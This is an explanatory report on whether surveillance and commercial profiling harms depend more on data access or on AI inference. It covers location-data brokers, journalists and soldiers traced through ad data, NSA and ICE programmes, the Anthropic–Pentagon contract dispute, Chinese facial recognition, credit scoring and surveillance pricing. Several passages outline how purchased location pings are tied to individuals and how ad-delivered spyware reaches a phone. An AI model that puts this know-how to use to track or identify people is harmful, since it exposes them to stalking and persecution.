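A US broker gave the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* a free sample of location data covering two weeks of 2025, with 100 million locations from about a million devices. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (August 2026) reports that the reporter Nicolas Baudoux used it to see where a colleague had been. Ingo Dachwitz, a German reporter who had let a weather app track his location, found his own data in a similar sample.

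The sample contained an average of seven locations per device per day, which can be enough to show where someone sleeps and works. Only linking phones to people took skill, and it took little. A phone that is at a reporter's home at night and the newspaper's office during the day is probably the reporter's, and anyone who knows both addresses can search for it with ordinary database software. The committee warns that AI makes it easier to attach names to such data, but doesn't mention AI being used in any of these identifications. AI would help more with naming all of the million owners, because someone would have to find out who lives at each address.

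These identifications show what a hostile buyer could do, but evidence of attacks on journalists is harder to find. Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist, has been threatened and followed while in exile in Berlin. Another free sample revealed her home and other places she went. She fears that the Egyptian authorities used such data, but nobody has shown that they did. Buying data leaves no trace on the victim's phone, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is. Someone with the means to track a US-based journalist told the Committee to Protect Journalists that they were asked to do it and refused. If software could have done the job, the client might not have needed that person's cooperation.

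In April 2026, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told Senator Wyden that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel. The command gave no further details, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US military personnel are reportedly being targeted using location data* (2026), so it is not publicly known whether the data guided any particular attack.

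Tracking people with commercial data is well established. In 2016 a defence contractor used it to follow special forces from their US bases to a secret staging post in Syria. More recently, *Wired* and two German outlets used billions of coordinates from a broker to trace the movements of people at 11 US military and intelligence sites in Germany. *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* (Meineck, 2025) describes similar datasets, with 278 million locations, that could be used to spy on EU and NATO staff.

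To find soldiers, a buyer has to know where one base is, select the phones that appear there, and see where else those phones go. An attacker with a missile doesn't even need to link the phones to names. The parts that take skill are knowing which places to search and carrying out the attack. The contractor did this search years before LLMs existed, and AI would probably have saved only some time.

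Commercial phone data has been used to expose a specific person. Jeffrey Burrill resigned as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops in July 2021, as the Catholic news site The Pillar prepared to publish a story about him. The Pillar's *USCCB gen sec Burrill resigns after sexual misconduct allegations* relied on commercial records of a phone that had used the dating app Grindr almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020. The records also placed the phone at his office, his residence and bishops' meetings in other cities. In *Top U.S. Catholic Church official resigns* (Boorstein, Iati and Shin, 2021), some privacy experts said they could not recall a similar case.

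How the records reached The Pillar is still in dispute. Burrill later sued Grindr, alleging in *Burrill v. Grindr, Complaint for Damages* that a private Catholic foundation bought his data and passed it on. PPC Land's *Grindr pays 26m to settle UK claim over alleged HIV data sharing* reports that a Norwegian appeal court has since found that Grindr shared users' advertising IDs, GPS locations and the name of the app with advertising partners from July 2018 to April 2020. That period overlaps with the one covered by the records about Burrill, but the finding doesn't prove that his data came through those partners.

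Linking the data to a person was again the step that needed skill, because someone had to know Burrill's office, home and travel to pick out his phone. The Pillar also hired a firm to authenticate the data, according to The Washington Post's *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says*. After that, the name of the app was enough to infer most of what mattered, because near-daily use of a gay dating app is much stronger evidence of a man's orientation than any classifier's prediction from his face. AI would have added little to the search for one prominent priest. But the web-searching agents that assemble a profile for under 3 dollars could look up the workplaces and travel of thousands of clergy, which would make it practical to check them all.

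The advertising system can also give an attacker access to a person's phone. The attacker links an advertising ID to the person, then pays to show that phone an advertisement containing spyware, which can infect it without a click. As of August 2026, there were no publicly confirmed infections of this kind. Two months later, the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) described a report of at least 45 targeted devices at the news network Al Jazeera. Such an attack takes far more technical skill than buying a file, but if it succeeds, the attacker can read what the target wrote instead of having to infer it.

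### How accurate are broker segments?

Most of what brokers sell is less revealing than Burrill's phone records. Joseph Cox, a journalist who has covered the trade for years, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that even location data sometimes "isn't that good" and needs cleaning before use. Audience segments have done much worse in tests.

Neumann and colleagues used 2016 data to test more than 90 segments from 19 leading brokers. They compared the label a broker had given a web browser, such as "male", with what the browser's owner had told a survey company. The researchers report each label's precision, which they call accuracy, but they could not measure recall because brokers label only the people they think have a trait.

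| Label | Precision, average of brokers | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Male, aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Male | 42.3% | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

On average, an advertiser looking for men would have done better by picking people at random. Individual brokers' accuracy on this label ranged from 26 to 63 percent. The labels for interests appear much more accurate, but most people like sport or travel, so random picks would often be right too.

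The comparison with chance is less certain than it appears in the table, because the population figures did not come from the survey panel. If only 42 percent of the panel's members were men, the brokers' labels would have been no worse than chance. For travel, the researchers used the share of Australians with a passport, but the survey counted anyone who wanted to travel or read about it. The share interested in travel may therefore be higher, and the brokers' advantage over chance smaller.

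Part of the problem was the data. The label "male" was correct 51 percent of the time in households without children and 37 percent of the time in households with them. Neumann and colleagues suspect that family members were sharing devices, which would mix several people's browsing in one profile.

Better use of the data may improve targeting. In a separate test, six advertising platforms chose the brokers and websites for a campaign aimed at Australian men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59 percent of the advertisements reached such men, more than twice the 26.5 percent expected by chance. But the researchers checked these results against a different source, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the platforms' methods.

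Even this improvement was not always worth paying for. At the study's average costs, showing a banner advertisement to 1,000 men of the right age costs about $6.30 without targeting and $7.10 with it. For video, which costs more per showing, targeting cuts the cost from about $45 to $32. Advertisers can therefore profit from segments that are wrong about many individuals.

In a newer audit, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran five field tests with 15 brokers and found that coverage and accuracy varied with people's socio-economic status. If some people leave few records, even a better model will have little data on them.

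### Can AI repair a bad file?

Choi and colleagues tried to check their list of brides, which the seller would typically have advertised as at least 90 percent accurate. They searched a website that indexes 16 wedding gift registries. A quarter of the entries matched on name, city, state and wedding date, and 41 percent of the names did not appear at all. They also looked for signs of a wedding on some of the women's Facebook pages, and concluded that the list was roughly 50 percent accurate.

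That estimate may be too low. Facebook showed signs of a wedding for only half of the women whom a registry had confirmed, so it probably missed about half of the brides. It showed signs for 37 percent of the women without a registry match. If it missed half of the brides in that group too, about three-quarters of the group were getting married, and the whole list was about 80 percent accurate.

Whatever the true figure, checking made the list more useful. Wedding announcements are rarely false, so a burglar could keep the confirmed names and ignore the rest. The 5,000 names cost 1,000 dollars, and about 1,250 had a full registry match, so each confirmed name cost 80 cents, not counting the labour of checking. Accuracy matters more to a burglar than to an advertiser. A wrong name wastes about a dollar of an advertiser's postage, while Choi and colleagues estimate that investigating a wrong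 target in person could cost tens or even hundreds of dollars.

An AI agent could do this checking for many kinds of list. At up to 3 dollars per person, it would cost 15 times as much as the names, but much less than sending someone to look. Correcting the list would still depend on data access, because the corrections come from a registry or a Facebook page. A model that reads only the broker's file cannot detect that a wedding was called off.

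It can also make weak data look stronger. Suppose three brokers each label the same person male, each broker is right 60 percent of the time, and men and women are equally common. If the brokers make their mistakes independently, the chance that the person is male rises to 77 percent. If all three bought the label from one supplier, it stays at 60 percent. In the 2019 audit, two brokers had identical scores and sample sizes for both sport and travel. Unless this is a copying error, they were probably selling the same data. A model that is given both files but not their origins could easily count one guess as two pieces of evidence, and then write "he" throughout the profile without noting that the person's sex is uncertain.

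### Who would gain from better models?

The records on the journalists, the soldiers and Burrill, the priest, contained places and times, and Burrill's also included the name of the app. A better model could not have made these records much more revealing. Access was the binding constraint, so preventing the sale would have protected these people more than any limit on AI.

Making the records less precise can change whether data access or inference capability limits surveillance. The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026) reports that the US Army, Navy and Air Force had disabled advertising IDs on their devices by September 2026. In the article, Zach Edwards, who co-founded a privacy company, said this would keep soldiers' locations out of many bulk sales, but warned that others might still track them by combining technical details of a phone with network data.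 A buyer would then have to infer which records belong to the same phone, and better inference could make up for some of the missing data.

Segments are cheap to buy, but they give a buyer little certainty about any one person. A buyer can't use a better model to improve the label "male", because the broker keeps the browsing history it was inferred from. The broker can run a newer model on that history, and any company or government with equally detailed records can do the same with its own. The audits of segments are therefore a poor guide to what those organisations could now infer.

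## What changes when governments apply AI to data they hold?

Governments hold many records that brokers cannot sell, such as tax returns, visa files and intercepted calls, and they also buy commercial data. If the inference thesis is right, agencies have never been able to read most of this material, and AI should let them use records they have held for years. If the data thesis is right, AI should make less difference, because agencies already use the records that matter.

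### Did governments have more data than they could read?

In a 2004 audit, the US Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not reviewed about 120,000 hours of audio in languages linked to its terrorism investigations. One linguist listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 60 years to play it all once. The bureau had the recordings and the authority to use them, so the limit was the labour needed to review them.

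The National Security Agency's phone-records programme fits the inference thesis less well. The agency collected bulk records of which numbers had called each other and when, but not of what the callers said. An analyst started with a number linked to terrorism. Software then found every number that had been in contact with the first number, the contacts of those numbers, and their contacts. If each number has 75 contacts, three steps reach about 420,000 numbers. Analysts used about 300 starting numbers in 2012, so their results could have covered more than 120 million numbers.

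The software could search these records without anyone reading them. Yet in 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress replaced it in 2015 with a narrower scheme. The board later reported that the new scheme cost about 100 million dollars over four years and gave the FBI unique information only twice. Congress eventually shut that down too, as Just Security recounts.

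A better model would probably have added little, because the archive contained no words to interpret and investigators already knew much of its useful content from other sources. A government can therefore hold far more data than its staff can read and still gain little from analyzing it with AI.

Agencies have also lost track of what they hold. A 90-day review for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2022), examined commercially available information, the US government's term for data that anyone, including an agency, can buy. EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023) reports that intelligence agencies were acquiring more and more of it. The reviewers found that the agencies did not know how much they were collecting, what types it included, or how they were using it. Some of this data probably went unused, although poor record-keeping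 doesn't prove that.

### The cost of following one person

Collecting data once took a lot of labour too, but its cost fell long before LLMs existed. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), the lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani estimated what it costs the police to track one person for an hour. The last two columns of the table extend three of their hourly figures to 28 days of tracking.

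| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days | People tracked for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit by a team in cars | $275 | About $185,000 | 5 |
| GPS device on a car | $0.36 | About $240 | About 4,200 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | Under $30 | More than 33,000 |

Bankston and Soltani argued that the high cost of tracking people had protected privacy because police had to choose their targets. As a rule of thumb for courts, they proposed that a new tracking method violates reasonable expectations of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the method it replaces.

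Their figures cover only the cost of obtaining a location. Officers who follow a car can see whom the driver meets, but a GPS device produces a log that someone must interpret. At an hour per log, 4,200 logs would take one analyst more than two years of full-time work. Cheap tracking therefore made analysts' time a more important limit, and LLMs are now making the analysis cheaper too.

### From matching identifiers to reading text

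Agencies have long used link-analysis software to save analysts' time. Just Security describes Palantir's Gotham platform, which combines many sources of data, and FALCON-SA, a Palantir tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used to connect government and commercial records. These tools match identifiers shared by different datasets. If a visa file and a police report contain the same phone number, and the report also gives a van's licence plate, the software can link the visa holder to the van, and then to every place where a camera recorded its plate.

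Older tools can match records only after someone has sorted the information into fields such as name, phone number and license plate. If an officer wrote only that "the cousin with the bakery" had lent someone the van, the software would have nothing to match. An LLM can read the sentence, look for relatives in other files, and check which of them owns a bakery, though it may pick the wrong cousin.

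Suppose an agency has 500,000 interview notes and an analyst needs three minutes to read each one. A single search would take one analyst 25,000 hours, or about 13 years at 160 hours a month. If a model can read each note for one cent, the search costs 5,000 dollars, and the agency can run a different search the next day.

LLMs also make it easier to start a search without a suspect. The phone-records analysts needed a starting number, but an analyst with an LLM can ask who fits a description. Just Security's examples include asking who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views, who is likely to join a protest against ICE, and who might organise an anti-abortion rally. Older software could search for group members or keywords, but it could not easily find people who had expressed a view in their own words.

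The answers may be wrong. Just Security cites a study in which five LLMs overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. As the earlier base-rate examples showed, such errors matter much more when searching for rare plotters than when listing supporters of a popular political cause.

### What US agencies buy

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to compel phone companies to hand over a week of location history, but agencies maintain that the ruling does not cover data they buy. Just Security describes three known military purchases. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Defense Intelligence Agency received smartphone location data that included devices in the United States. Several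 branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes browsing histories and the contents of communications.

The market where agencies bought this data now covers nearly everyone, according to the 2022 review quoted in Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data*. It offers information of a kind that agencies could previously obtain, if at all, "only through targeted (and predicated) collection", meaning collection that is aimed at particular people and begins with a specific reason for suspicion.

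Under a 2024 policy framework, intelligence agencies must give "sensitive" commercial data extra protection. But Just Security points out that the framework doesn't list location data, or any other category, as sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal volume of data on activities that reveal a person's "pattern of life". Agencies also choose which safeguards to use, such as restricting access or deleting information about Americans.

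The framework does not address how LLMs might weaken those safeguards. For example, an agency could delete every American's name from a set of messages, and an analyst could then use a model to work out who wrote them. The re-identification experiments suggest this would succeed for only some people, but an agency with other files to match against would have an advantage over most of the researchers. According to AI Analytics, a website that tracks policy documents, a later intelligence community memorandum replaced the framework and requires public reports every two years.

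The intelligence community published its first report on the sensitive data it buys in September 2026. Sherman (2026) writes in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that the short document gives new statistics on how much of this data the agencies buy, and some information about how they use it and what they spend on it. Sherman argues that the report also widened the transparency gap between intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement, and that law enforcement should have to make similar disclosures.

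In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau buys data that it uses in law enforcement operations (FedScoop, 2026). When Senator Wyden asked him to commit to not buying Americans' location data, Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools". He did not say in that answer how much data the bureau buys or whether it analyses the data with LLMs.

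European intelligence agencies buy commercial data too. *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies*, from the think tank interface, recommends that oversight bodies review agencies' activity logs and regularly assess why the agencies use the data. It also suggests that these bodies explore using AI to review contracts, since they are short of staff as well. AI could therefore ease the labour limits on oversight as well as surveillance, but only if agencies let oversight bodies see the records.

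### Immigration enforcement

US immigration agencies draw on a wide range of records. Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* cites reports that officials used a medical-bill database to find people to deport, that airlines sold passenger data to the Department of Homeland Security, and that border officials used online advertising data to track people's movements. These uses depended mainly on getting the records. For example, an arrest team can use a current address from a medical bill even if nobody analyses the rest of the bill.

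In January 2026, the news site 404 Media described ELITE, a Palantir tool that shows ICE officers potential deportation targets on a map. The tool provides a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. Software can compare several old addresses and choose the most likely one, but a recent clinic record would often help more than a better model.

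ICE also uses a Palantir tool that summarises incoming tips with an LLM and can translate those in other languages, according to the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of its AI systems. This saves the staff who sort tips some reading, but a summary can't show whether a tip is true. If people send false tips about their neighbours, faster processing could lead officers to the homes of more falsely accused people.

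A 2025 trial over the US government's efforts to deport pro-Palestinian students and academics produced a rare account of the labour behind political profiling. Peter Hatch, a senior ICE intelligence official, testified that his staff had received more than 5,000 names, mostly from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of critics of Israel. They wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. Du and colleagues reported a cost of 59 cents per profile for Twitter accounts. At that rate, profiling all 5,000 people would cost about 3,000 dollars.

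Labour may not fully explain why 5,000 names led to only 200 reports. Many of those listed may have been US citizens, whom ICE cannot deport, or may have done nothing that officials thought justified a report. Still, the case shows that examining everyone on even a modest list can occupy a team of analysts. The names were already public, so neither a warrant rule nor a ban on buying location data would have kept them from ICE.

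### Anthropic's two exceptions

Whether to restrict data or AI became the subject of a contract dispute in 2026. *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, an order by federal judge Rita Lin, describes how it began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, and the Pentagon had used special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the civilian one but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

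That autumn the two sides began negotiating a wider deployment. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to all but the same two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, and said the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

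Anthropic wanted the surveillance exception partly because it feared that Claude might retrieve much more information than an analyst intended and accidentally break privacy laws. The company also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Better testing might address the first concern, but a more reliable model would also make surveillance that violates rights more effective.

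Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in the February statement that warned about assembling scattered data. He argued that the government can legally obtain the materials for mass surveillance because it can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A contract that permits every lawful use would therefore let the Pentagon use Claude to assemble those records into profiles.

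The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the surveillance Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon also objected to a private company deciding how the military could operate.

### What counts as mass surveillance?

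Amodei and the Pentagon both claimed to oppose mass surveillance of Americans, but they defined it differently. Suppose the Pentagon buys the locations of a million phones and uses a model to identify which owners regularly attend protests. Under Amodei's argument, this would be mass surveillance. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count large purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance, so it could promise to obey the ban on such surveillance and still run the search. The government's definition also excludes foreign intelligence programmes that collect Americans' communications without a warrant.

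OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract for lawful uses and said the agreement banned mass domestic surveillance. After criticism, it announced in March 2026 that it had added wording against the deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with personal data the government buys. As written, this addresses the purchases that worried Amodei. The protection still depends on what counts as deliberate, because a search aimed at foreigners can also return information about Americans.

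The Pentagon still had access to capable models after Anthropic's refusal. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. If those vendors' models were good enough for the same work, one company's refusal would raise costs and cause delays but would not make inference capability scarce.

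### The lawsuits

Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one designation and the wider bans, and in Washington over the other. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views and had denied it due process.

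Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, so Lin focused on the additional measures. In March she temporarily blocked them, finding that they appeared designed to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon. The law behind the San Francisco case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin reasoned that a company's open insistence on restrictions is no reason to suspect it of future sabotage. On 27 August she struck down the supply chain risk designation made under that law and, according to Reuters, also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

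The Washington appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 decision of 25 September. The majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person", whatever their motive, might "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function to the government. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

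The Pentagon had also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive military operation abroad. Officials said this made them doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company also pointed out that the government had banned contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. That requirement is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger, though the Pentagon may have needed time to replace a system it depended on.

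The majority found no retaliation because it believed the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its support for AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means something deliberately subversive. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the ruling discourages other developers from using contracts to limit surveillance, even though the court did not decide whether searching purchased data counts as surveillance.

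For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in November 2026.

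### Rules for national security AI

The strength of the Pentagon's reply to Anthropic depends on how well existing rules limit what agencies do with AI. In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework that governed how agencies used AI on their data, including data they had purchased. Just Security considers it an important step but criticises it for giving agencies too much discretion and relying almost entirely on internal oversight.

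Trump rescinded both documents on 5 June 2026 and issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires agencies to use AI consistently with civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how. The administration scheduled a more detailed framework for September 2026. Even a strict duty to follow the law would not stop an agency from running models on records it had bought legally.

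Another presidential memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 of 2025, affects whom agencies might look for. It aims to combat domestic terrorism, but Just Security argues that its broad wording lets the government target organisations and people who oppose the administration, including groups it suspects of foreign ties. An LLM could help agencies search their files for such ties, but officials would still decide which ties to treat as suspicious.

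### How Chinese police data built better models

Evidence from China shows that a government's data can improve its suppliers' technology, so data access can increase inference capability. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won contracts with public security agencies. Such a contract can give a company access to surveillance video, which it can use to train its software.

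All the contracts brought in money, but some gave access to much more data than others. The economists measured this difference by how much surveillance video each agency could collect, and compared the software that companies developed before and after winning contracts. Companies whose contracts gave access to more data developed substantially more commercial software afterward than those whose contracts gave access to less. This makes it less likely that government money alone explains the result, though agencies with many cameras may also differ in other ways, such as by setting harder tasks.

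If the finding is right, limiting what a police force collects or shares could also slow the development of tools that companies sell elsewhere. This probably matters more for facial recognition than for reading text, because a police force can rent a capable LLM without sharing its own files first.

A companion study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Andrew Kao, found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The researchers used changes in the weather, which affect whether people protest, to help separate cause from effect. The places they studied had cameras and police to act on the matches, so the result doesn't show that software alone would suppress dissent.

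The evidence on language models is newer and consists mostly of plans and leaks. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with code and sales pitches for a tool to monitor social media. According to the pitches, the tool collected posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could see these requests but could not confirm that the tool worked as described.

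In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples that unknown creators had built to help an LLM flag sensitive writing. The topics included rural poverty, corrupt police and Taiwan. One example used the saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter" to suggest that power does not last. A keyword filter would probably miss the political meaning because none of the words are sensitive by themselves. Human censors could already recognise such hints, but they could not read every post.

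In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI did not find that anyone had built the system. The system would mostly do ordinary record-matching, which police could do without an LLM if they had the bookings and a list of the people they considered dangerous.

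## Do commercial and political harms depend more on data or on models?

Companies can refuse people credit or charge them more, and political campaigns can try to change their votes. Researchers have measured data's contribution to credit scoring, and the separate contributions of data and models to persuasion. How drivers' records reach insurers is well documented, but there is much less evidence on personalised prices.

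### Credit scores from ten traces

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop in 2015 and 2016. The shop lets customers pay after delivery, so it has to predict who will default. It bought credit bureau scores based on people's debts, payment histories and other records. The researchers compared these scores with a "digital footprint" of ten facts that almost any website can record when someone visits or registers. These included the customer's device, operating system and email provider, the time of day, and whether they had mistyped their email address.

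Among customers with a bureau score, 0.9 percent defaulted. The rate was 2.0 percent for people who ordered between midnight and 6 a.m., and 5.1 percent for those who mistyped their email address. Combining operating system and email provider separated customers further. Among Android users with a Yahoo address, 4.3 percent defaulted, compared with 0.4 percent of Mac users with an address from T-Online, a relatively expensive German internet provider.

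The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than guessing. The earlier scores for telling apart pairs of people by their faces or Facebook Likes are also AUCs.

The bureau score alone had an AUC of 68.3 percent, and the digital footprint alone had one of 69.6 percent. Together they reached 73.6 percent, because the footprint mostly contained information that the bureau score lacked. The footprint also worked about as well for people whose credit history was too short for a bureau score, so it could help some of them borrow.

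These scores are still a poor guide to whether any one customer will default. Out of 1,000 Android users with a Yahoo address, about 957 would pay. The shop screened out customers with a predicted default rate above 10 percent, but if its predictions were right, nearly nine in ten of those just above the cutoff would have paid. This screening also removed the riskiest customers from the data. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of “On the Rise of FinTechs”*, raised sample selection as a minor issue and questioned what the results imply for long-term loans.

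Berg and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than LLMs, for all three scores, so the 5.3-point gain over the bureau score came entirely from ten extra facts. They did not try a more powerful model on the same facts, so their results can't show how much one would have added.

### What this implies for banning particular data

If a legislature banned the shop from using credit bureau scores, the AUC would fall from 73.6 to 69.6 percent, and the shop would keep more than four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Banning the footprint instead would reduce the AUC to 68.3 percent. Neither ban would do much to stop the shop from sorting its customers by risk, because each source can partly replace the other. Banning both would remove all the data these models use.

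A ban on one kind of fact may also fail if another fact can stand in for it. The shop did not ask customers what they earned, but owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of a high income. A German credit bureau may use sex and age in ways that US lenders may not, and Berg and colleagues expect regulators to watch whether digital footprints act as proxies for facts that lenders may not use. A legislature could instead list the facts that lenders may use. But a short list could shut out people without a credit history, and lenders who predict less accurately may charge everyone more. In the journal version of the study, Berg and colleagues (2020) report that using the footprint reduced default rates.

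### How driving data reached insurers

General Motors (GM) offered a feature called Smart Driver through OnStar, its connected-car service. Smart Driver recorded drivers' locations, hard braking, rapid acceleration and seatbelt use as often as every three seconds, according to Location Business News' *FTC Bans General Motors from Selling Driver Data for Five Years*. GM sold driving data to the brokers LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk. The brokers could then sell it to car insurers, which could charge higher rates to drivers they considered riskier, as Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) explains.

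GM ended Smart Driver in April 2024, less than two months after *The New York Times* exposed the sales. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that GM had collected and sold data from millions of vehicles without properly telling drivers or getting their consent. It also accused GM of using a misleading enrolment process.

The FTC finalized its settlement with GM in January 2026. For five years, GM may not share location or driving data with consumer reporting agencies, a legal category that includes these brokers. For 20 years, it must get explicit consent before collecting or sharing data from connected vehicles. The Auto Wire's *FTC Bans GM From Sharing Driver Data With Insurers* adds that GM must delete data it had already collected but does not have to pay a penalty.

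Data access was the limiting factor here. An insurer with hard-braking data can count how often each driver brakes hard without any advanced AI. An insurer without it would have to guess from facts such as age and address, and even a much better model could not work out from those facts how someone drove on a given day. However, the case was about consent, so it didn't establish how many drivers paid more, or how much more.

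Drivers of GM cars can still send their data directly to insurers in return for discounts, as the FTC told people who commented on the settlement. This gives them a choice that Smart Driver often did not. But insurers may start to treat drivers who turn down the discount as risky, as in the earlier example of the smokers.

### What is known about personalised prices

Insurers used GM's data, and they have long charged people according to risk. In personalised pricing, by contrast, the seller uses personal data to estimate how much a customer is willing to pay. A seller might charge more for infant formula to a shopper who needs it urgently, even though serving that shopper costs no more.

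In a staff study of what it called surveillance pricing, the FTC (2025) examined documents from six companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey, that sell or advise on pricing tools. Together they had at least 250 clients, including grocery stores, clothing shops and sports betting companies. Some tools set prices for whole stores, while others built a profile of each shopper from purchases, location and small actions, such as how far they scrolled or how much of a video they watched. A company could then use the profile to choose which discounts to offer or which products to show first.

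The study confirms that companies sell these tools and that many businesses use some of them. Its most worrying examples are hypothetical. In one, a shop infers that someone is a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results. In another, a betting site detects a visitor moving the cursor to close the page and shows a pop-up to keep them there. BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), a law firm's review, notes that the staff discussed only hypothetical uses. Some of the six companies also disputed that their tools set individual prices.

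Several of the companies claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several claimed increases of 1 to 4 percent in profit margins. These figures come from the sellers' own documents and marketing, and they can include higher sales, lower costs and price changes that applied to every customer, so they do not measure how much extra anyone paid because of their personal data. The staff said they were still studying the effects on prices. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the agency had rushed out findings from only a couple of months of documents.

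Since then, the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative has investigated Instacart, a grocery delivery company, and found that it had run pricing experiments (*Groundwork Celebrates Passage of New York’s One Fair Price Act*, 2026). But a company can run such an experiment by assigning prices at random, so different prices alone don't prove that it used personal data. Shoppers rarely see what others pay, and witnesses at a US Senate hearing in August 2026 stressed how hard it is to detect pricing based on personal data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026).

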